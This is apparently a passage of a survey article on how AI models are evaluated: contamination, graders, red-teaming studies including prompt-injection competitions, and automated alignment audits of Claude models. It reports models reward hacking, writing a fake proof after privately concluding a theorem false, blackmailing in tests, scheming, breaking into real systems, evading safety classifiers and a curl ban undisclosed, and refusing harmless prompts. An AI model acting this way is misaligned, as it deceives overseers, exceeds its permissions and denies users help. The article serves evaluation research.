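Published test questions can end up in a model's training data. If the chatbot was trained on the suite's prompts with good answers, it may learn to answer that it knows of no papers about one parish but still invent papers about another. Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason. A developer who finds a 2% failure rate on old prompts and 14% on new ones of the same kind should suspect that the old prompts leaked into the training data.

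Even developers can lose track of what a model has seen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the model had been trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this because the training data had also included the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of scores on the public puzzles with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. Without that set, nobody could have told how much of the score came from having seen the puzzles.

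A model with web access may also find the answers during the test. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts online. When Anthropic improved its checks on a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6, it found 11 problems that the system had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the system still solved eight of them, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The leaks made little difference in this case, but Anthropic had to rerun the problems to find that out.

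### When passing the test becomes the goal

Developers can deliberately train a model on a suite's criteria, for example by using the grader as a reward signal, and this may well reduce the fault being tested. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety* that measuring models against common safety objectives will make them safer over time. It also warns that models can do well on benchmark data used in training and badly on anything else.

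Training on a suite's criteria can exaggerate an improvement even if none of the questions leak. Suppose 15% of the chatbot's answers cite a paper that doesn't exist, 5% cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and 80% are sound. The suite checks only whether papers exist, and the developer uses it as the reward, with one point for each answer that passes. Under the idealised training formula from the first section, with $\beta = 3$, the share of answers citing non-existent papers falls to 0.9%, while the share citing real papers that don't support the claim rises slightly, to 5.8%.

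The suite's failure rate has fallen by a factor of 17, but the share of bad answers has fallen only by a factor of three, from 20% to 6.7%. A separate test that the developer never uses in training, checking whether papers support the claims, would show the difference.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, points out that training may also make misbehaviour harder to detect without removing it. A clean test result is then weak evidence of good behaviour, because the test might have missed the fault. Predictable questions and superficial grading make faults easier to miss. For instance, if the grader rewards cautious language, the chatbot may learn to add "please verify these sources" to a list of invented papers.

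### When the question is wrong

Models sometimes fail a test because the test itself is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that uses unit tests to decide whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems, which it chose because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the full benchmark.

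A flawless programmer could therefore fail about one problem in six. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model could pass a flawed test by reproducing the expected solution from its training data. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. This selection is good for finding tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong solutions. A developer who wants to find both kinds should also read some passing solutions.

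The chatbot's suite could have the same problem. Suppose it includes a parish that is thought to have no literature, but a local history society published a pamphlet about it in 1911. If the bibliographic database lacks the pamphlet, a model that correctly cites it will fail. Six such prompts would account for a tenth of the failures if a model failed 60 prompts, but half if it failed only 12. Faulty prompts therefore make up a larger share of the failures as models improve.

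### Wording and format

The form of a question can also affect the result. Anthropic notes that scores may change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on how the answer options are arranged. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends several kinds of prompt for each task because small differences in wording can lead to different answers. Its example is asking how to make an explosive device or how to make homemade fireworks, but these aren't quite the same request, so a model might reasonably treat them differently. The rewordings by Angell and colleagues are better evidence because they kept the request largely the same.

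The request "Give me three papers on this subject" implies that papers exist, while the question "Has anyone written about this?" doesn't. Suppose users send the chatbot each one equally often, and it invents papers in 25% of its answers to the request and 1% of its answers to the question, for an overall rate of 13%. An update then lowers the rate for the request to 15% and raises the rate for the question to 5%, so the overall rate falls to 10%. A suite that used only the question would show the chatbot inventing papers five times as often.

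### When refusing earns full marks

Safety suites often count refusals, which are easier to identify than good answers. Anthropic objects that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, which would leave people in crisis without help. The company writes that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" in such cases.

A count of refusals can miss a model's weakness on harmless prompts. According to eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'*, most of OpenAI's models scored about 0.99 for declining harmful prompts in results published in May 2025. On harmless prompts, the best model scored 0.80 and the others between 0.65 and 0.79. The test on harmful prompts had become too easy to show meaningful differences between the models, a problem OpenAI calls saturation.

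Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal. In biology and cybersecurity, it wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that could enable harm. Grading this is much harder than counting refusals. The grader has to recognise which details are dangerous, so the developer needs experts to check the grader's decisions.

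Even a good measure of a model's answers doesn't measure the harm they cause. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the damage it does. A paper the chatbot invents does little harm if the user looks it up and finds nothing, but it could do a great deal if a doctor relies on it.

### From single questions to conversations

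Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. In the company's example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may seem harmless, but together they can reveal a plan for a romance scam.

A fixed script can't respond to what the model says, so Anthropic has another model play the user. This makes the test more realistic but less uniform, since two versions of the tested model may have different conversations. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, so it is more likely to fail a longer conversation. If it has a 1% chance of failing on each reply, independently of the others, it will fail about 10% of ten-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply ones. The developer has to keep the number of replies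 the same for a fair comparison.

### What a score allows a developer to claim

Anthropic distinguishes between observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, and causal tests, which examine whether a particular change altered the behaviour. Suppose the chatbot's failure rate rises from 3% to 15% after an update. The rise shows that the new version is worse, but the update may have changed the training data, the reward and the system prompt. To attribute the rise to the reward, the developer would have to train two versions that differ only in the reward and run the suite on both.

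Researchers have not always included such comparisons. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute complained in 2025 that many tests for scheming "lack hypotheses and control conditions". In the blackmail study, the researchers deliberately blocked the model's harmless options. If it planned to email the chief executive, for example, they added to the scenario that he was on a plane. This can show that blackmail is possible, but the rate of blackmail depends on how many other options the researchers left open. Running the same scenario without the threat of a shutdown would help show whether the threat caused the blackmail.

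In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis advises readers to treat evaluations as experiments and ask what the researchers measured and which claims the result supports. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much about untested settings.

The setting can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic now recommends contained environments with real-time monitoring, and it has paused many tests that give models internet access. These changes make testing safer, but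 testing a model without internet access is less like the conditions in which many people use it.

Anthropic wants developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so that others can repeat the test. It recommends that developers who can't do everything at once start by defining what to measure, checking model graders against human judgments, and reporting the uncertainty.

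## How do human and automated red-teaming compare?

Human red-teamers can respond to the model's answers, unlike a fixed test suite, and software can now do this too. Software did better than people in one large published study and worse in another, mainly because the studies counted success differently and involved very different numbers of attempts.

### How an exercise runs

The organisers first choose a target, either a model alone or an agent, which is a model that can act through tools such as email. They write instructions for the attackers on what misbehaviour to look for, and recruit testers or set up an attacking model. They also set a budget of time or attempts, decide who judges whether an attempt succeeded, and choose what to report.

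Red-teaming practice varies at every step. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works, 38 with human testers and 190 on automated methods, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Human testers had thirty minutes in some exercises and two weeks in others, and they ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. An automated attack may stop after a fixed number of queries or when it no longer improves. Human testers sometimes judge for themselves afterwards which attempts succeeded, while in some automated exercises a grader scores every answer and the attacking program uses the score to revise its next attempt.

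Ganguli and others described in 2022 an early exercise at Anthropic in which people were told to "make the AI behave badly" and left to use their own judgement for much of the rest. In the same year, Perez and others gave one language model a single sentence of instruction and had it attack another. According to Feffer and colleagues, people now usually receive an objective and often rules about what they must not do. Attacking models typically receive a role to play, and often an output format and a statement that ethical constraints don't apply to them.

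Public competitions offer prizes instead of recruiting a team. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants competed for a share of $171,800 by trying to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 anonymised models. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Nearly 2,000 people took part, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

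### Where automation did better

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who used software succeeded more often. They analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges from February 2024 to March 2025. Crucible is a free website with challenges such as getting a model to reveal a secret, and users can type into a chat window or connect a program. All seven researchers work at Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible and supplies sample code for connecting a program.

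The researchers counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 47.6% of the cases they worked on entirely by hand and 69.5% of those in which they automated at least part of the work. They solved 76.9% of the fully automated cases and 63.1% of those that combined manual and automated work. But only 347 cases, about 5% of the total, involved any automation.

Dreadnode didn't ask users whether they had automated their attacks, so the researchers inferred this from the logs. They labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after three requests therefore always counted as a manual failure, which lowers the manual success rate. For less obvious sessions, the researchers applied a statistical classifier and language models to the timing and content of the requests.

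The automated sessions also had many more attempts. The study gives averages of 472.5 for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones, but the first figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. If the manual figure is correct, the automated average was at most about 72. Across the whole site, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would have a 15% chance of at least one success, and a session of 72 would have a 76% chance. Real attempts aren't independent and the challenges differ in difficulty, but the number of attempts alone could produce a large gap in success rates.

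People working by hand had a higher success rate than automation on five of the 30 challenges. On "extractor", the most popular challenge, they solved 33% of cases, compared with 27% for automation. On "librarian", the rates were 41% and 25%, but only about four users automated their work. On the other three challenges, similarly few users automated their work or the rates differed by one percentage point.

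Mulla and colleagues suggest that people do better than automation where a challenge needs creative reasoning. Their evidence is muddled, since they also report that people were faster on some challenges that needed systematic exploration, which is supposed to be automation's strength. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. However, the researchers point out that people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a minute or two.

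The largest problem is that users chose their own method. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about language models than the average visitor, and may be more determined. One user made 37,698 attempts, over a sixth of the total, while 41.1% of users solved none of the challenges. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the mix of challenges doesn't explain its lead, but the users' skill might. To find out, Dreadnode would have to assign users at random to the chat window or a program.

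### Where people did better

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human attackers with an automated search on the same 29 scenarios. In each, an AI agent performed a task for a user, and the attacker tried to redirect the agent by planting instructions in material it would read, which is called an indirect prompt injection. The scenarios combined several models with different defences. More than 500 people took part through a competition, which offered a first prize of $8,000 and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge.

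At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios. The automated search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 (69%). This comparison favours people because it compares many participants with a single run of the search. If each of 100 people had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.4%. The researchers think that several independent runs would improve the search's results considerably.

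Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two participants did worse than it. Even this comparison is imperfect, since participants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The results from Crucible and from Nasr and colleagues are therefore more similar than they look. In both, a program did better than most of the individuals it can be compared with, though three participants is a very small sample. People clearly did better only when hundreds of them were counted as one attacker. The budgets and tasks also differed. The median Crucible user made 18 attempts across all challenges, whereas Nasr and colleagues' participants were competing for substantial prizes. Many of the scenarios also put a defence in front of the model.

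More recent evidence on automated attackers is mixed. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that some earlier programs designed to learn to attack through reinforcement learning found no successful attacks on leading models, and so had no successes to learn from. By contrast, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition, reported in March 2026, in which 464 people achieved 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The comparison is rough because the people and the programs had different tasks. *Climbing the Hill* also names an exception, the attacking model that OpenAI introduced in *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI hasn't released it, so outsiders can't compare it with human testers.

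Some papers that report better results from automated than from human red-teaming use no live testers. The "human red teaming" baseline in *AutoRed* (2025) consists of stored prompt sets such as StrongREJECT. Nobody adapts those prompts to the model's answers, so scoring higher than they do can't show that a program is better than a person.

Zhang (2025) argues in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that automation should make human testers more proficient, and warns that too much of it can reduce their freedom to decide what to try. Automation can spare testers some distressing material, but someone still has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output of their own automated attacks.

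### Single prompts and whole conversations

Results also depend on whether attackers can continue after a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies with 2,006 single prompts each, or 30,090 in total. They also analysed 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, attacks in conversation |
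|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had almost the same attack success rate on single prompts, but in conversation Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant to single prompts and the second most resistant in conversation. The single-prompt and conversation rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models. Three of those, all from Amazon's Nova family, had a lower rate in conversation.

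An attacker in a conversation can begin with the same message as someone who has only one try, so with the same goals and equally good attacks, the chance of eventual success shouldn't have fallen for those three models. The two sets of attacks evidently differed in more than the number of turns. Cisco's researchers deliberately included single prompts that tend to succeed, and they describe their analysis as comparative, not causal. The rise from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't measure the effect of extra turns alone.

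The conversation rate is also a share of attacks, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each. If attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded independently 11.2% of the time, about 43% of its conversations would include at least one success. That figure would be much closer to 11% if the successes all fell in the same few conversations.

Small differences in the ranking could easily be due to chance. With about 466 attacks per model, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, and six models fell between 11% and 14%. The large reversals are well outside that margin.

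Conley and Chang don't say whether people or software held the conversations, so their study can't show which attacks better. Cisco, which sells security products, concludes in its own summary that protection has to come partly from outside the model, and says the findings are meant to inform its product Cisco AI Defense. That conclusion suits the company's business, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

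### How instructions change the result

Two teams with the same target and budget may get different results because their instructions differ. Feffer and colleagues tested this with five instruction texts, all written for people, from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three areas of harm (to autonomy, the body and the mind) and at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For harm to the body, the broadest version named only that area, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular way of causing it.

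The researchers used AI attackers instead of people throughout. GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open model, read each set of instructions and wrote 100 attacks, which software then refined. The researchers ran these against five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each answer on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

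| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the risk | broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the type of harm, which the averages don't show. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific. GLM-5.2, one of the target models, gave harmful answers to 13.9% of attacks under the broad physical-harm instructions but about 5% under the more specific ones, probably because its training makes it refuse when an attack names a severe harm.

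Medium-length instructions did worst. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the attacking model use its prior knowledge and long ones give it plenty of information, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. Examples may work because the model can imitate them, whereas a formal definition may trigger a refusal. If the attacking model is the one refusing, human testers given the same definition may well react differently.

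The results for examples and definitions are the least certain. The researchers controlled the area of harm and the level of detail, but examples and definitions came with the original texts. With only five texts, each effect compares two or three of them with the rest, and those texts differ in many other ways. The study's statistics also overstate the certainty of the results on length, because the 100 attacks written from the same set of instructions have a lot in common. The evidence on length comes from 45 texts rather than 20,812 independent trials.

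The effects were also modest. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of model. However, all five targets were open models from two developers, Mistral and Zhipu. Success rates across the 15 models Cisco tested ranged from 2% to 65% on identical prompts, so the target would probably matter much more in a more varied group.

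The researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target. It succeeded more often as an attacker and resisted better as a target, and the main patterns held. They still call for studies with human testers and don't regard the simulations as a substitute. If an automated red-teaming exercise finds few harms of some kind, the reason may be that nobody told the attacker to look for them.

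### Why success rates don't carry over

One exercise can produce very different success rates, depending on what its organisers count.

| Exercise | One count | Another count |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible challenges | 2.0% of attempts succeeded | Users solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried |
| Gray Swan competition, 2025 | 3.4% of attempts succeeded | Every model failed at least once |
| Competition reported in March 2026 | 3.2% of chats led to a success | 12.8% of submissions succeeded |
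| Nasr and colleagues' 29 scenarios | The best full participant succeeded in 75% | Participants together succeeded in 100% |

The two figures for the 2026 competition differ because participants could try an attack several times before submitting it. Reports of 13% and 3% could therefore both describe the same people attacking the same models.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* shows how this can mislead researchers. An earlier paper reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack generated 392 answers to each harmful request and succeeded if the best-scoring one was harmful, whereas the older attack was judged on a single answer. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. The comparison therefore couldn't show which attack was better.

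The Microsoft researchers also sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests, without any attack. In an earlier study that generated one answer per request, 31% of requests had succeeded. When the researchers generated 50 answers per request, at a setting that made the answers more varied, 83% succeeded. The best of the 17 attacks in the earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries, though under a different judge. Most of that attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from the repeated tries.

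Equal numbers of tries don't make a comparison fair if the goals differ. Some of those 160 requests were barely harmful, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests on political activities, the Microsoft researchers found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

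Judges can also make different errors on different models. In an example from the same paper, two models each misbehave in half of all attempts, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge raises more false alarms and misses fewer failures with the second model. Human and automated judges may also disagree. *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports that in one tournament of automated attacks, the software judge consistently gave higher success rates than the human judges, who awarded no points against one of the defending models.

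Even the same exercise may produce a different success rate when repeated. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a success rate describes only one session and recommend averaging over several. They also warn against comparing applications built for different purposes, since a banking chatbot needs to be tested with attacks related to banking. Comparisons are safest when they come from a single exercise that uses the same goals, number of tries and success rule for every model, and when the organisers have checked the judge's errors on each model.

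### Does red-teaming lack structure?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argued in their 2024 survey that red-teaming generally lacks structure and agreed standards, and proposed a list of questions that organisers should answer and document. The 2026 review of 228 works supports much of this. It found thirteen ways instructions vary, and two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same harm may differ in almost all of them. Some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

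Some exercises never produce a public report. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by NIST, the US standards agency. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Some of the official risk categories were reportedly too vague to be useful. NIST didn't publish the finished report, and people familiar with it said this was to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. Without the report, it is hard to tell how serious the faults were or which systems had most of them.

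Practitioners reply that red-teaming has a different purpose from measurement, which is why Microsoft's red team contrasts it with benchmarking. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the team also says that automation widens coverage but human oversight remains indispensable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* accepts that some exercises aim only to find faults, not to produce a rate. NIST makes a related case for competitions, arguing that organisers learn more about a defence by letting people attack it freely, because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to each target.

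This is a good answer when the result is a specific failure, because the developer can try to reproduce it regardless of the tester's instructions. But it is a poor one when a developer cites a red-teaming exercise to show that a model is safe, or safer than the previous one. A lack of findings is only informative if readers know what the testers looked for, how hard they tried and who judged the results.

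Organisers can add much of this structure without scripting the testers. The 2026 competition fixed the behaviours in advance, hid the models' names, shuffled their order for each participant and removed duplicate attacks. Nasr and colleagues let human judges settle disputes about the automatic scoring. Gray Swan now runs its prompt-injection competition regularly, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants may become more skilled from one round to the next, so a developer that wants to know whether its new model is more resistant than its old one should enter both in the same round.

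## Can an AI auditor take over the human tester's work?

Red-teaming software usually tries to draw out a behaviour that its organisers have named, while a person probing by hand is freer to follow up on an odd reply. An automated audit gives this freedom to a language model, the auditor, which converses with the model under test (the target). A model grader then scores the result. Anthropic described such an audit in detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also reported findings from its employees and from a review of training transcripts, so readers can compare the audit with two other checks.

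### From an instruction to a score

The process starts with 207 instructions that Anthropic's staff compiled by hand, each asking the auditor to investigate a behaviour or try a style of attack. Some give the target an apparent opportunity to undermine its own safeguards, often with a motive to do so. Others have the auditor play an uninformed or delusional user, to see whether the target humours them. A few are deliberately bizarre, such as asking the target to communicate only in a small set of meaningless symbols.

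The auditor, a version of Claude trained to imitate a human evaluator, then works alone. It can write the target's system prompt and send messages that appear to come from a person. It can offer the target imaginary tools, such as an email program, and make up their results. It can also write the start of a reply for the target to finish (prefilling). If a line of questioning reveals nothing useful, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. Most conversations lasted 32 turns, 16 from each side.

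Rewinding is useful for testing sycophancy. The auditor states a controversial view, asks what the target thinks, then rewinds the conversation and states the opposite view. A sycophantic model agrees both times. Anthropic found the models very consistent in this test. A human tester can do the same in a second window, but won't repeat it hundreds of times.

The auditor can sample several continuations and proceed from a bad one, so its successes, like a red team's, are weak evidence of how often the target misbehaves.

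At the end of each conversation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored it from 1 to 10 on ten dimensions, including whether the target did something dangerous, deceived the auditor, tried to manipulate it emotionally, took unexpected initiative, or did something bizarre. Anthropic ran 414 conversations per model, two for each instruction, and took a score above 5 to mean that the behaviour was reasonably likely to be present. People rejoined the process at this stage and spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several versions of the model.

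Anthropic warns against taking the scores at face value, because they depend on a "largely-arbitrary choice of auditor instructions". For example, a model can't report wrongdoing to the authorities unless a scenario contains wrongdoing. The company considers comparisons between models more informative, though these still need error bars. A classifier searched the 414 transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, and flagged 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for the older Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Sonnet 4. The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it could be chance. The 5-point gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is just outside its margin if all the conversations are independent, but inside it if the two conversations from each instruction tend to turn out alike. Anthropic adds that Opus 4's actions were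 often more extreme, which a count doesn't capture.

### Three checks on Claude 4

Before the launch, Anthropic asked employees to spend at least an hour each exploring the two models and report anything surprising. They filed more than 100 formal issues and raised a similar number informally, split about evenly between the models. The issues concerned mildly harmful answers, sycophancy, hallucination, and lying about the output of code. None was a major alignment concern that Anthropic's existing evaluations had not covered.

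The review of training transcripts looked at what the model had done during reinforcement learning. Staff used two tools, Clio and Docent, that help people search and summarise large collections of transcripts. They found reward hacking, and they found episodes in which Anthropic had accidentally set an impossible task. In one, the model had to prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that for all real numbers

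$$6(xy+yz+zx) \;\le\; (x+y+z)\left(x+y+z+\sqrt{3(x^2+y^2+z^2)}\right)$$

The model tried $x=y=z=-1$, which makes the left side 18 and the right side 0, and concluded in its private reasoning that the theorem was false. It considered telling the user, but wrote a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem. A tester who saw only the answer could have run the proof in Lean and found that it failed, but she would have needed the reasoning to learn that the model had already concluded the theorem was false.

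The audit contributed most of the evidence on extreme behaviour. Anthropic doesn't give the source of every finding, but it calls the audit transcripts its biggest single source of information about Opus 4's alignment. In simulated settings, early versions of the model followed system prompts that asked for serious harm. One version, set up as a shopping assistant for the dark web, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. An employee testing a chatbot for an hour is unlikely to write such a prompt, and most employees would feel uneasy about continuing.

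The audit did not necessarily make the employees redundant. "Novel" here means not already found by the other evaluations. If the employees had tested first, they might have discovered the sycophancy and false claims about code, and the audit might have only confirmed their reports. They also tested the models in roughly their final form, after Anthropic had spent months repairing faults in earlier versions. Most of the alignment evaluations ran only on Opus 4, while half of the employees' issues concerned Sonnet 4.

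Nor does anyone know how many faults there were to find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. If one check finds $n_1$ kinds of fault, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the same method estimates the total as

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the audit had found 20 kinds of fault and the employees 10, all of them already on the audit's list. The method would then estimate 20 kinds in total, which would mean the audit had found them all. But the method assumes that a fault's chance of being on one list is unrelated to its chance of being on the other. Both a 32-turn audit and an hour of probing would miss a fault that appears only after a model has worked unattended for a day, and the estimate would leave it out. Anthropic rightly says its exercise gives only "weak assurance" that any remaining blind spots don't involve ordinary use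 in AI research and development, which is presumably much of what its employees do.

People also had to work out why the model was misbehaving. While investigating the harmful system prompts, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. It restored the data and changed its training in several other ways. Another early version sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional poultry company. Staff traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from one of Anthropic's own published experiments, which had ended up in the pre-training data without the prompts that explained the fiction. An auditor that could only talk to the model could have reported either symptom, but finding the cause required examining the training data.

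Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying it. Anthropic never got results from the same tests on the finished model. Instead, it used similar scenarios from its own audit, along with other evidence, to conclude that the behaviour was now roughly in line with its other models. The audit also did part of the work of an outside tester, although it would have been better evidence if Apollo had repeated its tests.

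### The same channels on Claude Opus 5

By July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its audit had grown about eightfold, to some 3,200 investigations per model. These came from about 1,600 scenarios, most written by hand, and a judge scored each investigation on several dozen dimensions. One investigation could contain dozens of conversations, because the auditor could restart a conversation as well as rewind it. The auditor could also give the target real tools on an isolated computer, whereas the older auditor had to invent the tools' output. Some scenarios continued real sessions from inside Anthropic, including ones in which a model had acted recklessly.

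The company reported what it had learned through four channels.

| Channel | Material | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Informal reports** | Comments from staff and outside pilot users | Unsupported claims followed by theatrical retractions; made-up data; a condescending tone; endless re-checking; doing less than the user asked |
| **Monitoring of internal use** | Internal traffic, including some evaluations | Attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions; answers that misstated how the model had reached them; one case of guessing passwords |
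| **Training review** | Summaries of about 1.5 million episodes | Confident answers that the model's reasoning didn't support; final answers that differed from its private conclusion; unrequested changes to code |
| **Automated audit** | About 3,200 investigations | Less cooperation with misuse than any other model tested; less reckless use of tools; slightly more disregard of explicit constraints than Mythos 5; a slightly condescending tone |

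The condescension appeared in both the informal reports and the audit. The overconfidence appeared in the informal reports and, more clearly, in the training review. In one visual puzzle, the model's reasoning said the answer was probably B, but its reply told the user that only B kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had checked. Pilot users could not see such reasoning during training, but they noticed when the model made a claim and then took it back.

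The audit's main results were favourable, and by its measures Opus 5 was the best-aligned model Anthropic had tested. These results are compatible with the complaints, because the audit was built around misuse and dangerous initiative, and a model can improve on both while people using it at work find it tiresome. Anthropic says that some of the informal feedback didn't match the trends it found when it tried to measure the same things, but it doesn't say whether it believes the feedback or the measurements were wrong.

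Monitoring can catch behaviour too rare for an audit. Anthropic saw attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 ordinary completions, a sample of 3,200 has only a 27% chance of containing an example. An audit can do better by inventing situations that provoke the behaviour, but somebody has to think of them. Monitoring found one case in which the system prompt forbade the model to fetch web pages with the command-line program curl. The model reasoned its way to an exception, used curl, and didn't tell the user. An AI investigator then helped to interpret the case by examining the model's internal activity. It found signs that the model was considering how a grader would see the action, and that it represented what it was doing as deceptive.

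Anthropic also had a model, Mythos 5, check the people's work. It gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussion channels and asked whether a near-final draft of the alignment assessment was fair. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest and often self-critical but found two main shortfalls. The draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports and early measurements suggested that it could pass their claims on to users unverified. The draft also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims during the pilot and later withdrew them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, revised the text, and said it would add multi-agent scenarios and better measures of overconfidence.

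The first of these shortfalls is the Opus 5 assessment's best example of pilot use exposing a gap in the audit. The audit had limited coverage of such settings because it relied on a finite list of scenarios, even though that list was eight times longer than in 2025.

### What changed Anthropic's mind

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it assessed the overall alignment risk as very low. In September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations, including the break-ins to real computer systems mentioned earlier. The assessment therefore changed because of real incidents, not a poor audit score. Anthropic kept the risk at "low" for Opus 5.5 later that month. It has since published a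 separate account of unintended actions seen in evaluations and internal use, according to *Alignment*, its research team's web page.

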